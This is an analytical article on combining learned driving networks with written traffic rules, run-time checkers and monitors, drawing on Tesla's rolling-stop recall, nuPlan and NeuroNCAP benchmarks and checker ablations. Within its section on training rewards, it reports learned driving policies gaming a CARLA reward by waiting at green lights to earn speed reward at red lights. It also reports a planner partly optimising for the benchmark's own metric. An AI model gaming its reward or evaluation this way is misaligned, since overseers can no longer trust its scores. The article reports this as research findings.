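The proposed method leaves the model unchanged and trains a separate anchor for each tag. An anchor is a string of 20 artificial tokens that the model receives along with the question, and it captures what distinguishes its tag from similar ones. A single anchor shared by all the tags scored only 0.260. Written definitions scored 0.764, close to the learned anchors, but needed 17 times as much input. The gain from 0.513 to 0.804 is 29.1 percentage points, or 57% in relative terms, not 29.1% as the paper reports.

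The system retrieves a provision only if the scene has every one of the provision's tags, so extra tags make the car miss laws and missing tags make it obey laws that don't apply. For example, if the model wrongly adds the tag "tunnel" to a speed rule for roadworks on expressways, the car will apply the rule only in tunnels. If the model leaves out "expressway", the car will apply the rule at roadworks on every road. About a quarter of the tags chosen by the best method are wrong, which is too many for a car to rely on unchecked. But a lawyer could check them all, since 310 provisions with about five tags each come to only about 1,550 tags.

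In the next stage, the model turns the retrieved provisions into lists of what the car must and must not do. Jian and colleagues tested this on 896 combinations of tags drawn from 5,897 recorded Chinese traffic scenes, and measured how many words the output shared with human-written answers. The new method scored 0.733 for duties and 0.772 for prohibitions, against 0.364 and 0.390 for the best alternatives. These are large gains, but "give way to pedestrians" and "give way to cyclists" share most of their words, so the scores don't measure how often a car would get a wrong instruction.

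The researchers also tried the method in practice by attaching legal requirements to more than 1,500 kilometres of road on OpenStreetMap, a free online map, in nine areas of the United States and China where robotaxis operate. This shows that the method can cover a lot of road, but not that the requirements are correct.

They then built a monitor that runs in the car and compares the car's movements with traffic law in real time. At a national competition in China, it checked 20 self-driving systems from research institutions on real roads with simulated traffic. More than half failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians on crossings, and 85% crossed or straddled lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings. The test was easier than ordinary driving in one respect, because the monitor was given the positions of other vehicles and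 did not have to detect them.

### Where a rule can act

Engineers can use the same rule at several points between the map and the brakes. The table gives an example for each.

| Where the rule acts | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | The navigation software leaves out a banned left turn | Cannot handle duties that depend on other road users |
| Planner constraints | The planner cannot choose to overtake in a no-passing zone | Planning can become slow when there are many rules |
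| Training rewards | The network loses points in simulation for rolling through a stop sign | Makes violations rarer but does not rule them out |
| Lookup while driving | A language model reads the local law on stopped school buses and advises the planner | Delays and invented rules |
| Run-time check | A separate part rejects a trajectory that fails the stop-sign formula | Needs reliable perception and a lawful fallback |

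Manas and colleagues describe working research versions of the no-passing and school-bus examples. The second survey, *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (Manas and Paschke, 2025), reports most of the weaknesses discussed here. With methods based on formal logic, the worst-case planning time grows exponentially with the size of the rules. A planner that has only two tenths of a second can't wait that long, so engineers have to keep the set of active rules small, which is one reason to find the relevant provisions first.

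A firm can combine these methods. If training has already penalised the network for rolling through stop signs, the run-time check will rarely have to reject a trajectory, and the car will make fewer abrupt stops. A rule applied only in training may not survive in recognisable form. Manas and Paschke observe that explicit knowledge often becomes an implicit or soft constraint after machine learning.

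### Rolling stops, first coded and then learned

Tesla's cars have broken the stop-sign rule under both hand-written code and a learned network, which makes Tesla the best available test of whether traffic law has to be written explicitly into the software.

The hand-written version began in October 2020 with a software release for drivers who were testing Full Self-Driving. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a car could cross an all-way stop without stopping if seven conditions held: the driver had turned the feature on; the junction was an all-way stop; the car was moving at less than 5.6 miles per hour; the software had detected no relevant moving cars nearby; it had detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby; visibility was sufficient; and every road into the junction had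 a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. If any condition failed, the car stopped fully.

This is a formal rule with a premise and exceptions, much like the formulas above, but it contradicts the law. A car using the feature at its top speed corresponds to car B in the table. After two meetings with NHTSA officials in January 2022, Tesla agreed to a recall and disabled the feature in 53,822 cars with a software update.

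Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). His claim had some basis, since a car doing 2.5 metres per second can stop within about 40 centimetres once the brakes engage, and the feature's conditions excluded any junction where the software had detected cross traffic. But those conditions relied on the cameras to detect every pedestrian, and a full stop gives a car more time to detect one it first missed. Tesla knew of no crashes linked to the feature, but 15 months of use by a limited group of testers could not have revealed a small increase in risk.

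Writing the rule down made the offence easy to identify and remove, though it did not make the car lawful. Officials could discuss seven stated conditions, and Tesla could switch the feature off in a single release. Hand-written code did not rule out less deliberate offences either. A wider recall in February 2023 covered 362,758 cars, and Fortune (2023) reported that the faults included incomplete stops and failures to follow speed limits.

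The learned version appeared that August, when Musk broadcast a drive in a car running version 12. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports his claim that no line of code told the car to stop at a stop sign. At one junction the car slowed down, drove over the stop marking and carried on. Ashok Elluswamy, who was in the car, said only 0.5% of human drivers actually stop at stop signs, according to Tesla's data. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to make full stops because regulators insisted on them.

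If Elluswamy's figure is right, a million recordings of drivers at stop signs contain about 5,000 full stops, so a network that copies the typical driver will roll through stop signs. Deleting the rolling stops would leave little data. Tesla could instead give the full stops more weight in training, or record people deliberately driving correctly. It has taken the second approach in Europe, where its trained operators have driven nearly 2 million miles to collect high-quality examples.

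Either way, engineers have to define a full stop before they can select examples of one. Their selection code, the kind that Mobileye warned about, must do something like the calculation in the table, including choosing a threshold such as 0.1 metres per second. The rule that Musk said was no longer in the code therefore still existed in Tesla's training process. The remaining disagreement is whether to put the rule in the training data, which makes full stops more likely, or in a checker, which can reject each rolling stop as the network proposes it.

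Tesla's 2025 tests on fixed routes in six European cities show roughly what training achieved. The safety driver intervened in 191 of 2,707 encounters with stop signs, a pass rate of 92.9%. The pass rate for keeping out of bus lanes was also 92.9%. The cars passed all 1,181 tests on giving way to trams and 99.9% of those on giving way at cycle lanes. Tesla classes none of the failures as safety-critical.

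Imitating human drivers would probably produce this pattern. Nearly all drivers give way to trams to avoid a crash, but many roll through stop signs and some use bus lanes. The cameras may also contribute, since they can misread a sign or a lane marking more easily than they can miss a tram. The network has learned most of the law from examples, but failing at one stop sign in 14 is far too often for a car without a driver.

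### Speed limits and the flow of traffic

Tesla's case for human-like driving is stronger on speed. If a car keeps strictly to the limit while everyone else exceeds it, other vehicles will constantly close in from behind. The car may also have detected the wrong limit. In its argument for European approval, Tesla calls learned driving incompatible with "rules-based, deterministic regulations" and asks for permission to exceed the detected limit when surrounding traffic does.

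To support the request, Tesla examined moments when its test cars in Europe had exceeded the detected limit with other vehicles nearby. In 98% of the 680 higher-speed samples, the car was at or below the median speed of the traffic around it. This is good evidence that the network doesn't drive faster than most of the surrounding traffic. However, the comparison doesn't test whether those speeds were legal, because a car doing 58 km/h in a 50 km/h zone passes if the surrounding traffic is doing 60.

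European authorities disagree over automated speeding. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's supervised self-driving system in April 2026. TimesLIVE's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a Swedish Transport Administration letter warning that automated speeding "risks undermining the legal framework". The agency wanted other EU states to reject the system unless Tesla removed the speeding function. Estonian and Danish officials replied that the driver remains responsible for obeying the limit.

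In September, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, called on the EU to reject two of the system's speed functions (*Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, 2026). Tesla then asked to tighten its own limits. RDW approved the change in November, according to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). In a 50 km/h zone, the maximum falls from 75 km/h to 55. A car has 2.25 times as much kinetic energy at 75 km/h as at 50, and 1.21 times as much at 55. EU member states may vote on the system on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

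The 10% cap is a written rule that limits what the learned driver may do, regardless of how Tesla builds it into the software, even when the rest of the traffic is faster. The Estonian and Danish answer also works only while a human sits behind the wheel. In a driverless car, the firm has to decide how far to bend the law, and a regulator will want to know what it decided. Before version 12 reached customers, Teslarati reported that American safety officials were studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to copy human habits such as creeping at stop signs.

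Many driving conventions have never been in any statute. *Robust Traffic Rules and Knowledge Representation for Conflict Resolution in Autonomous Driving*, a 2022 proposal by Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, gives the example of a driver who signals another car to go first. A network can learn such habits from recordings without anyone writing them down. Rulebooks can include learned habits too. Censi and colleagues put hand-written safety rules at the top and learn some of the lower rules from observed driving, such as how much room local drivers leave when they pass an obstacle. The car can then adapt to a city's habits while the rules at the top stay the same.

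### Local rules and new laws

A firm that operates in several countries needs several versions of the law. Censi and colleagues suggest starting with a base rulebook for rules that apply everywhere and refining it for each place. They prove that three kinds of change never reverse an existing preference in the rulebook: ranking two rules that had no order between them, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule with the lowest priority.

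Some new laws need to rank above existing ones. If a country introduces a duty to pull over for ambulances, for example, that duty should outrank the rule against crossing a solid line. The proof does not cover that change, and engineers would have to retest the car's behavior even in situations that seem unrelated to ambulances.

Changes in the law are harder to build into a purely learned driving system than into one with written rules. If a country increases the minimum distance for overtaking a cyclist from 1 metre to 1.5 metres on 1 January, an engineer can change one number in the written rules and give it a start date. A network trained on recordings has only examples from the old law, and new recordings will show many drivers keeping their old habits for months. Its developers could retrain it in simulation, but they would need to write the 1.5 metres into the reward. The problem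 is smaller for rules that appear on signs, because a network that has learned to read speed limits can obey a new one without retraining.

Written rules also need maintenance. Jian and colleagues used a language model because they considered formal rule sets labour-intensive to build and costly to update. Governments could share the work by publishing the law in machine-readable form, and the US Federal Highway Administration began developing a prototype database in 2021. Language models can also translate statutes into logic, but when Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke tried this in 2022, the models sometimes left out quantifiers, the parts of a formula that distinguish "every vehicle" from "some vehicle". Today's models are much better, but an error that makes a car give way to only some pedestrians is serious enough to justify a human check.

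Exceptions may be the hardest part to write. They include the police officer at a red light and the broken-down lorry that a driver may have to cross a solid line to pass. A checker that couldn't allow that crossing would leave the car stuck behind the lorry. Jian and colleagues accept that future systems need more flexible ways to justify temporarily departing from a rule.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

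The most direct test would run the same learned driver on the same routes twice, once alone and once with a check against written traffic law. Researchers would count violations per 1,000 occasions when a rule applied, as well as collisions and needless stops. Lawyers who didn't know which version was driving would judge the doubtful cases.

Three kinds of situation would test whether a driving network needs a separate check based on written law: a rule that most drivers break, such as the full stop; a rule that changed the week before; and a lawful exception, such as an officer waving cars through a red light. If the network alone handled the commonly broken rule and the new one, firms would have little reason to put written law in the car. If the check often blocked the car from making lawful exceptions, it would be doing harm.

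The number of trials needed depends on how often the systems fail. If the network alone failed at 7% of stop signs and the checked version at 1%, a few hundred stops with each would be enough to show the difference. To distinguish one failure in 1,000 from two in 1,000, researchers would need more than 20,000 stops with each. To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below one in 1,000, a firm would need about 3,000 stops in a row without a failure.

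Stricter compliance may prevent crashes for some traffic rules but not for others. Running a red light is clearly dangerous, and in 2025 NHTSA investigated Teslas that had crashed after doing so. It is less clear that rolling stops are dangerous. The 2022 recall removed the feature from tens of thousands of cars within weeks, but there were no known crashes beforehand, so crash counts could not show whether the change improved safety. A firm with millions of cars could repeat the comparison at enough junctions to find an effect, by measuring near misses and emergency braking at all-way stops before and after a change in how its cars stop.

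## What controlled tests show

A simulator can run the same scene with and without a checker or hand-written planner, which is impossible on a public road. In most published comparisons, the version with the checker or planner does better. The size of the benefit depends on how the simulator moves the other cars and what its score measures, and in a few tests there is no benefit.

### A rule-based planner beats the learned ones

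nuPlan is a public simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. A planner receives a detailed map and the true position and speed of every road user, then drives for 15 seconds through a scene from the recordings. Other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the planner's car by following the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula mentioned earlier. The score runs from 0 to 100 and averages progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort. If the planner causes a collision or leaves the road, its score for that scene usually drops to zero.

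*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2023) compared planners on 1,118 such scenes, a set now called Val14. The paper's own planner, PDM-Closed, has no learned parts. It follows the centre line of the route and generates 15 candidate trajectories from five target speeds and three positions in the lane. It simulates each candidate for four seconds, with every other road user keeping its present speed and direction, and drives the one with the best score for rule compliance, progress and comfort. If that trajectory would lead to a collision within two seconds, the planner brakes.

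PDM-Closed scored 93 with recorded traffic and 92 with reactive traffic. The best learned planner in the comparison scored 73 and 72, below the car-following formula alone (76 and 77).

The ranking reversed in open loop. PDM-Closed scored only 42 for predicting the human driver's path over eight seconds. A small network called PDM-Open had the best score, 86, although its only inputs were the route's centre line and the car's own motion, with no information about other road users. It scored 50 and 54 in the closed-loop tests, and in one scene its small errors accumulated until it left the road. The same trade-off appeared within a single planner. Cutting the formula's maximum acceleration from 1 metre per second squared to 0.1 raised the planner's open-loop score from 38 to 48 but lowered its closed-loop score in reactive traffic from 77 to 54.

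The result is strong evidence against choosing a driving system by how closely it imitates recordings. It is weaker evidence about end-to-end driving, because no planner in the comparison had to interpret a camera image. PDM-Closed also never changes lanes, which does little harm to its performance in 15-second scenes.

### Learned planners catch up

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) and *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) report scores for newer planners alongside their own. Test14-hard consists of scenes that are difficult for PDM-Closed, and interPlan adds unusual situations, such as crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians.

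| Planner | Type | Val14, recorded traffic | Val14, reactive traffic | Test14-hard, reactive traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 75.2 | 41.2 |
| Look's lattice planner | Rules | 90.0 | 90.4 | 79.3 | – |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.9 | 82.8 | 69.2 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 91.2 | 85.4 | – | 37.0 |
| CaRL | Learned by trial and error | 91.3 | 90.6 | – | – |
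| GIGAFLOW | Learned by trial and error | – | 93.8 | – | – |
| Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement | Hybrid | 94.3 | 92.9 | 82.0 | – |
| FlowDrive with rule-based refinement | Hybrid | 94.8 | 93.0 | – | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | Hybrid | 95.6 | 94.2 | – | 54.1 |

The 20-point gap of 2023 no longer exists. GIGAFLOW, a closed-source model, beats PDM-Closed in reactive traffic. It learned by driving against copies of itself and never trained on nuPlan's recordings.

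Rules still help when the network stays the same. Refinement, which uses written rules to select or repair the network's trajectories, adds 10 points to Diffusion Planner's reactive score on Val14 and 13 on Test14-hard. It adds almost 8 points to FlowDrive's reactive score on Val14.

A total score can hide a trade-off between safety and progress. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports the two separately. In reactive traffic, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 97.9 out of 100 for avoiding collisions and the CaRL planner scored 97.1, while CaRL made slightly more progress (91.3 against 90.3). With recorded traffic, PDM-Closed was 0.7 points ahead on collisions and 2.3 behind on progress. The safety difference is small, and part of it may come from PDM-Closed covering less distance.

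### Scripted traffic favours scripted planners

PDM-Closed builds its candidate trajectories with the same formula that moves nuPlan's reactive traffic. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by replacing the scripted cars with a learned model of human traffic while keeping the planners the same.

| Planner on Test14-hard | Score in scripted traffic | Score in learned traffic |
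|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid (PDM-Closed plus a learned part) | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Replay of the human driver's recording | 68.8 | 85.9 |

Switching to learned traffic reverses the order of the rule-based and the better learned planners. In learned traffic, Diffusion Planner avoided outright failures, such as severe collisions, leaving the road or barely moving, in 84% of scenes, against 81% for the rule-based PDM-Closed. On a set of randomly chosen scenes, however, PDM-Closed stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 8 points to 2. One of the weaker learned planners lost points in learned traffic.

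The last row gives the best reason to distrust the scripted version, in which a recording of a competent human scored below PDM-Closed. The comparison is partly unfair to the human, since a recording cannot respond when a scripted car leaves its original path. But the scripted cars also behave oddly. They stick to the centre of their lanes and can drive through junctions as if the planner's car weren't there. On the researchers' measure, times to collision in the learned traffic were about four times closer to those in real recordings than times in the scripted traffic were.

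nuPlan-R may lean the other way. Its traffic model and most of the learned planners imitate recorded human driving, so planners of that kind may find its traffic unusually predictable. Peng and colleagues also used Diffusion Planner as the test car when they checked how realistic their traffic was.

The scoring is another source of bias. Dauner and colleagues say that PDM-Closed ranks its trajectories with a function that closely resembles nuPlan's own metric, so it is partly optimising for the score it is judged on. *MDG* (2025) marks planners that use such knowledge with an asterisk, and its own learned planner finishes marginally behind them. *CoPlanner* (2025) attributes its smaller gains on Test14-hard to its reliance on a PDM-style score, which is a poorer guide in those scenes. A planner can score well without copying the metric. Look's lattice planner uses its own costs and comes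 within 3 points of PDM-Closed on Val14, although Look tuned those costs against the official score on 84 training scenes.

Two more limits affect every planner in the table. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) replaced PDM-Closed's constant-speed forecast with the true future movements of all other road users, and the score rose only from 92.8 to 93.8. A benchmark in which constant-speed forecasts are nearly good enough contains few situations where people do something unexpected. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), nuPlan's developers chose not to make pedestrians and cyclists react to the car because their behaviour is hard to model, so a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van would keep walking whatever the car did.

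Researchers who work on learned planners have their own bias, which is to leave out rule-based planners. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), for example, excludes methods that rely heavily on rule-based post-processing because it aims to compare what the networks themselves have learned. That is a reasonable aim, but the resulting table can't help a firm decide whether to keep its rules.

### Crash scenes with and without post-processing

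*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski et al., 2024) tested end-to-end models on camera images. The researchers took 14 recorded sequences, inserted a car on a collision course, and rendered what the cameras would capture as the test car moved. Without a change of speed or direction, the cars would collide in about four seconds. The inserted car was standing in the lane, coming head-on or crossing from the side, and they ran each scenario 100 times with small variations.

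The two models, UniAD and VAD, both output a trajectory and readable lists of detected objects. UniAD normally includes a post-processing step that moves the planned waypoints away from places where it predicts other vehicles will be. The researchers switched this step off for UniAD and built an equivalent for VAD. They also wrote a crude rule that drives straight at constant speed and brakes if the model detects anything less than two seconds ahead and within two metres to either side. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

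| System | Standing car | Oncoming car | Crossing car | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, network only | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 | 88.6 |
| UniAD with post-processing | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 | 68.7 |
| VAD, network only | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 | 92.5 |
| VAD with post-processing | 28.7 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| Braking rule on UniAD's detections | 9.6 | 100 | 100 | 69.9 |
| Braking rule on VAD's detections | 6.0 | 100 | 100 | 68.7 |

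The networks usually detected the car. UniAD did so in 83% to 98% of cases within 25 metres, but still planned a path through it. These simulator results show the danger of side outputs described earlier.

The explicit step helped most where the right response was simplest. It cut UniAD's collisions with standing cars by more than half but made almost no difference with crossing cars. The braking rule did better than both full systems with standing cars but hit every oncoming and crossing car. It slowed the car before impact, and its average score for oncoming cars implies a collision at roughly 55% of the speed there would have been without braking.

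Post-processing also caused some crashes. It moves each waypoint separately, so it could push the later ones to the far side of the obstacle. The car then steered into the obstacle and accelerated just before impact.

Every scene in the test requires a reaction, so the scores don't show how often a system brakes needlessly. The simulator has no pedestrians, and the inserted car follows a fixed path. Learned models have since improved. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports a score of 2.38 out of 5 for oncoming cars, compared with 1.44 for VAD with post-processing and about 1.8 for the braking rule.

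### Replacing only the planner

In his main experiment, Look went beyond a braking rule. He kept UniAD's perception frozen and replaced its learned planner with complete textbook planners, which had no map and received only UniAD's detections. He combined four ways of finding a path with four ways of choosing speeds and small deviations along it, making 16 planners. He tested them on 436 scenes in HUGSIM, another simulator that renders camera images of real streets with extra cars inserted. HUGSIM's score multiplies the share of the route completed by an average of scores for collisions, time to collision, comfort and staying on the road, so a car that stops unnecessarily loses points.

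UniAD's own planner, including its post-processing, scored 32.0. Nine textbook planners scored higher and seven scored lower. The difference was larger than two standard errors for six of the higher-scoring planners and two of the lower-scoring ones. The best planner, which scored 41.8, searched for a drivable path around obstacles and then optimised the car's movement along it.

When a car was standing in the road, UniAD's planner hit it in 31 of 80 scenes and the best textbook planner hit it in 13. When other cars steered at the test car, the textbook planner did no better than UniAD's (12.9 against 13.9), because it relies on UniAD's forecasts, which didn't anticipate the swerve. In some of these scenes, UniAD's planner got out of the way in time because it drove faster.

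All 16 textbook planners collided less often per step than UniAD's planner, but only the best two also completed more of the route. The other 14 drove more slowly and completed less of it. Slower driving doesn't explain the best planner's lead over UniAD's, because its gain was largest (14.6 points) in scenes where the two drove at similar speeds and smallest (4.0 points) where it was much slower.

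Picking the best of 16 after seeing the results slightly exaggerates its lead, but the runner-up gained almost as much, and Look copied all the settings unchanged from a different benchmark. A more serious problem is that HUGSIM doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which makes it easier to go around obstacles. UniAD also dates from 2023, and a newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenes, ahead of every textbook planner.

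UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. The textbook planner completed 31 of those runs using the same perception output, so UniAD's planner was at fault in them. In 131 others, both planners hit a car, and the fault could lie with perception or planning. Look did not repeat the runs with true object positions, which would have distinguished the two.

### Removing a checker

Le Large and colleagues ran the cleanest test of a checker. Their system, Mosaic, runs PDM-Closed and the refined version of FlowDrive side by side. A shared checker rejects any trajectory that would cause a collision within two seconds, and a scoring function picks the better of those that remain. If neither passes, the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. They then tested Mosaic on the 1,118 reactive Val14 scenes with parts of the system removed.

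| Configuration | Score | At-fault collisions | Scenes scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed as published | 92.2 | 25 | 35 |
| Refined FlowDrive as published | 93.0 | 25 | 32 |
| Both planners, no checker | 92.8 | 40 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed with the shared checker | 92.4 | 17 | 28 |
| Refined FlowDrive with the shared checker | 93.4 | 15 | 23 |
| Both planners with the shared checker | 94.2 | 16 | 17 |

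There were 40 collisions without the checker and 16 with it. Le Large and colleagues inspected the 16 and attributed 12 to faults in the benchmark, such as scenes that begin just before an unavoidable crash. If the same 12 also occurred without it, the checker cut avoidable collisions from 28 to 4.

Once the checker was in place, adding a second planner did not reduce collisions further. It did help the car avoid other failures and keep moving, because when one planner's trajectory failed the check, the other's usually passed. Both trajectories failed in only 197 of 166,806 time steps, which amounts to about 20 seconds of emergency braking in 4.6 hours of driving. The researchers don't report how much of that braking was unnecessary.

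The published planners' original checks worked only below 5 metres per second (11 miles per hour) and braked half as hard as the new ones, so the drop from 25 collisions to 15 or 17 reflects both a wider speed range and harder braking. A drop of eight or ten scenes could also be partly luck. The checker also received the true positions of all vehicles, so the test did not include detection failures such as missing a half-hidden pedestrian.

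Mosaic's largest gain came on interPlan, where it scored 54.1 and neither planner alone reached 45. In scenes with crashed cars, each planner scored zero alone, but together they scored 29.8. However, the test had only ten scenes of each type, whereas *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes a full interPlan set of 335 scenes.

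### Enforcing traffic law while driving

*REDriver* (2024) tests run-time enforcement of Chinese traffic law on Apollo, driving software that mixes neural networks with hand-written logic. The researchers replayed scenes that had led Apollo to break a law. With enforcement on, the share of runs that complied rose by 30 percentage points for the law on lane changes and by 35 for one clause on traffic lights. The enforcement system couldn't enforce the rules on overtaking, right-turn signals or warning lights, which the paper lists as unsupported.

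*ProbGuard* (2025) covers four traffic laws in the Apollo simulator and reports a warning before every violation. This measures how early the system can predict a violation, but the car must still respond lawfully to the warning. The 100% detection rate also doesn't account for false alarms, so the experiment by Bansal and colleagues described earlier remains more informative about needless intervention.

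### Filters on learned policies and robots

Whether a filter works can depend on its design. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) tested different filters on learned policies that controlled groups of automated cars at roundabouts and junctions and were unsafe on their own. Only filters that kept a backup manoeuvre available prevented every collision on both the training map and a new one. Cars still collided with filters that checked one step ahead, even when those filters used exact vehicle shapes, while a backup-based filter with approximate shapes had no collisions. This supports the Simplex argument that the checker should test whether the fallback will still work.

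Filters for models that combine vision, language and action have been tested on robots, with mixed results. *VLPSA* (2026) reports three times fewer collisions than with a rival filter, and about the same rate of tasks completed safely. Some tasks failed because the filter pushed the arm off its path, or because the model kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching. According to *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), this happens because each correction can put the robot in a position that its training demonstrations did not cover, so the model's next action may be worse. The paper's remedy is to train on more varied demonstrations.

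*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports the least encouraging results. Its filters learned to enforce limits stated in words, but in two tasks between 46% and 72% of runs still ended in a collision when the filter worked from camera images. Filters that received the obstacles' positions directly had an easier task, and nearly all the nuPlan results above come from systems with that same advantage.

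### Rules in the training score

Sural and Rajkumar (2026), in *DriveSafer*, added written safety rules to an end-to-end driving model called DiffusionDrive. In training, the model lost points for leaving the drivable area, coming too close to other road users or moving jerkily. At run time, the system generated slight variations on the model's trajectory and chose the safest one based on a map and the predicted movements of other road users. The test used 12,146 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark in which other road users do not react to the car being tested.

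Scenes with a score of zero, which means a collision, leaving the road or driving in the wrong direction, fell from 653 to 340. The progress score rose from 82.2 to 84.4. Almost all of the benefit came from staying on the road, where failures fell from 448 to 154. The score for avoiding collisions hardly changed, from 98.2 to 98.3. Rules that compare a trajectory with a fixed map therefore helped far more here than rules that depend on forecasting what other people will do. The experiment does not separate the effect of the training penalties from that of the run-time choice.

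Jaeger and colleagues found that rules in training can also do harm. A popular reward function for driving in CARLA, a simulator with artificial towns, scores the model on how closely it matches the ideal speed, position and heading worked out by a simple rule-based planner. Some models learned to wait at green lights because standing still at a red light earned a steady reward for having the right speed, and they could collect more of it by staying for the next red.

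The researchers then quadrupled the number of examples the model learned from at each step, which developers need to do to train at scale. The driving score under this reward fell from 34 to 2. Under a simpler reward, based only on distance covered along the route, it rose from 21 to 38, and with 300 million examples the model reached 64. The simple reward still contains written rules. A collision or a red-light violation ends the drive, and speeding reduces the reward. These rules defining a violation did not cause the drop seen with the first reward, whose formula prescribed how to drive.

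PDM-Lite, a fully rule-based planner, beat the trained model with a score of 73 and hit other vehicles half as often. It averaged 12.5 kilometres per hour against the model's 16.4, and it had advance information about the hazard in each scene, so its lead is partly artificial.

Rules can also be used to train perception systems. Manas and colleagues cite work in which logical constraints raised detection precision by up to 3.95% when only a fifth of the data had labels. This figure measures only detection, so it can't be used to infer a collision rate.

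### A comparison that is not a safety test

Kapse's October 2026 comparison of end-to-end and modular driving is a synthesis of published literature. It adds a tool that recommends an architecture based on 12 yes-or-no criteria, such as a project's safety and data requirements. Applied to ten systems built between 1989 and 2023, the tool matched the developers' choice in seven cases, counting partial matches. This shows some ability to predict engineers' decisions, but the test did not measure whether the resulting cars crashed less.

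### An experiment that would settle the question

Each published test leaves something out. Le Large and colleagues removed a checker but supplied perfect perception, while Look used real perception but only one ageing model. A decisive test would use a current end-to-end model with readable outputs and compare four setups on the same scenes: the model alone, the model with a checker, a textbook planner using the model's perception, and that planner with the same checker.

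Each version should drive in both scripted and learned traffic, because Peng and colleagues showed that the choice of traffic can reverse the ranking. Each should also drive once with its own perception and once with true object positions, to show how many of the remaining crashes come from perception. An independent team should design the score and keep it secret from the developers, who would have to finalize all their settings before the test. The score should give separate figures for at-fault collisions, traffic violations, distance covered and emergency stops with no hazard present.

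The test would need crash scenes, to measure whether the explicit part prevents collisions, and ordinary driving scenes, to measure false stops. If the explicit part cut the collision rate from 1% to 0.5%, researchers would need about 4,700 crash scenes per version, four times the size of Val14, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Existing benchmarks are far too short to measure false stops. The checker in the earlier example, which makes one false stop every 28 hours, would probably get through all 4.7 hours of Val14 without one. To show with 95% confidence that a checker makes false stops less often than that, researchers would need about 84 hours of driving with no false stops.

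Testers should then run a sample of the scenes on a test track, with a real car and soft dummy targets, to check whether the simulator ranks the versions in the right order. Firms that already have a learned driver, a separate checker and a simulator could do most of this now. Waymo, for example, could switch off its validation layer in simulation and publish the counts with and without it.

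## Whether an independent checker can be proved reliable enough

Simulated crash scenes can show which version of a car is safer, but not how often the finished car will kill someone on real roads. Driving on real roads measures that directly, but deaths are so rare that a firm needs hundreds of millions of miles to say much about them. Engineers therefore also look for arguments based on the system's structure.

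### Miles without a death

If a type of car has λ deaths per mile on average, the chance that it drives n miles without one is about e^(−λn). When λn reaches 3, that chance is 5%. A firm whose cars have driven n miles without a death can therefore say with 95% confidence that their death rate is below

3/n

NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the US rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, so a firm needs about 273 million miles without a death to show that its cars match it. One death raises the requirement to about 430 million miles, and two raise it to about 570 million. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock (2016), got 275 million miles from 2013 data, which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover. Measuring the rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is no worse than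 the human one, would take 8.8 billion miles.

Injuries are easier to test for. Kalra and Paddock count 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough. But a low injury rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, because a car could be good at avoiding low-speed collisions and still fail at motorway speed.

Large fleets can now drive enough miles to assess death rates. Ten thousand cars on Kalra and Paddock's schedule would cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks, and Waymo reported more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Its announcement does not give the number of deaths, and Waymo's software changed over the years it took to drive those miles. A firm must also put its fleet on public roads to collect such evidence, which exposes the public to risk in the meantime.

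*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an aircraft system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait about 10 billion hours on average to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Human driving at 30 miles per hour produces about one death every 3 million hours, a rate that is far easier to check. Mobileye's target of one death per billion hours is closer to the aircraft system's.

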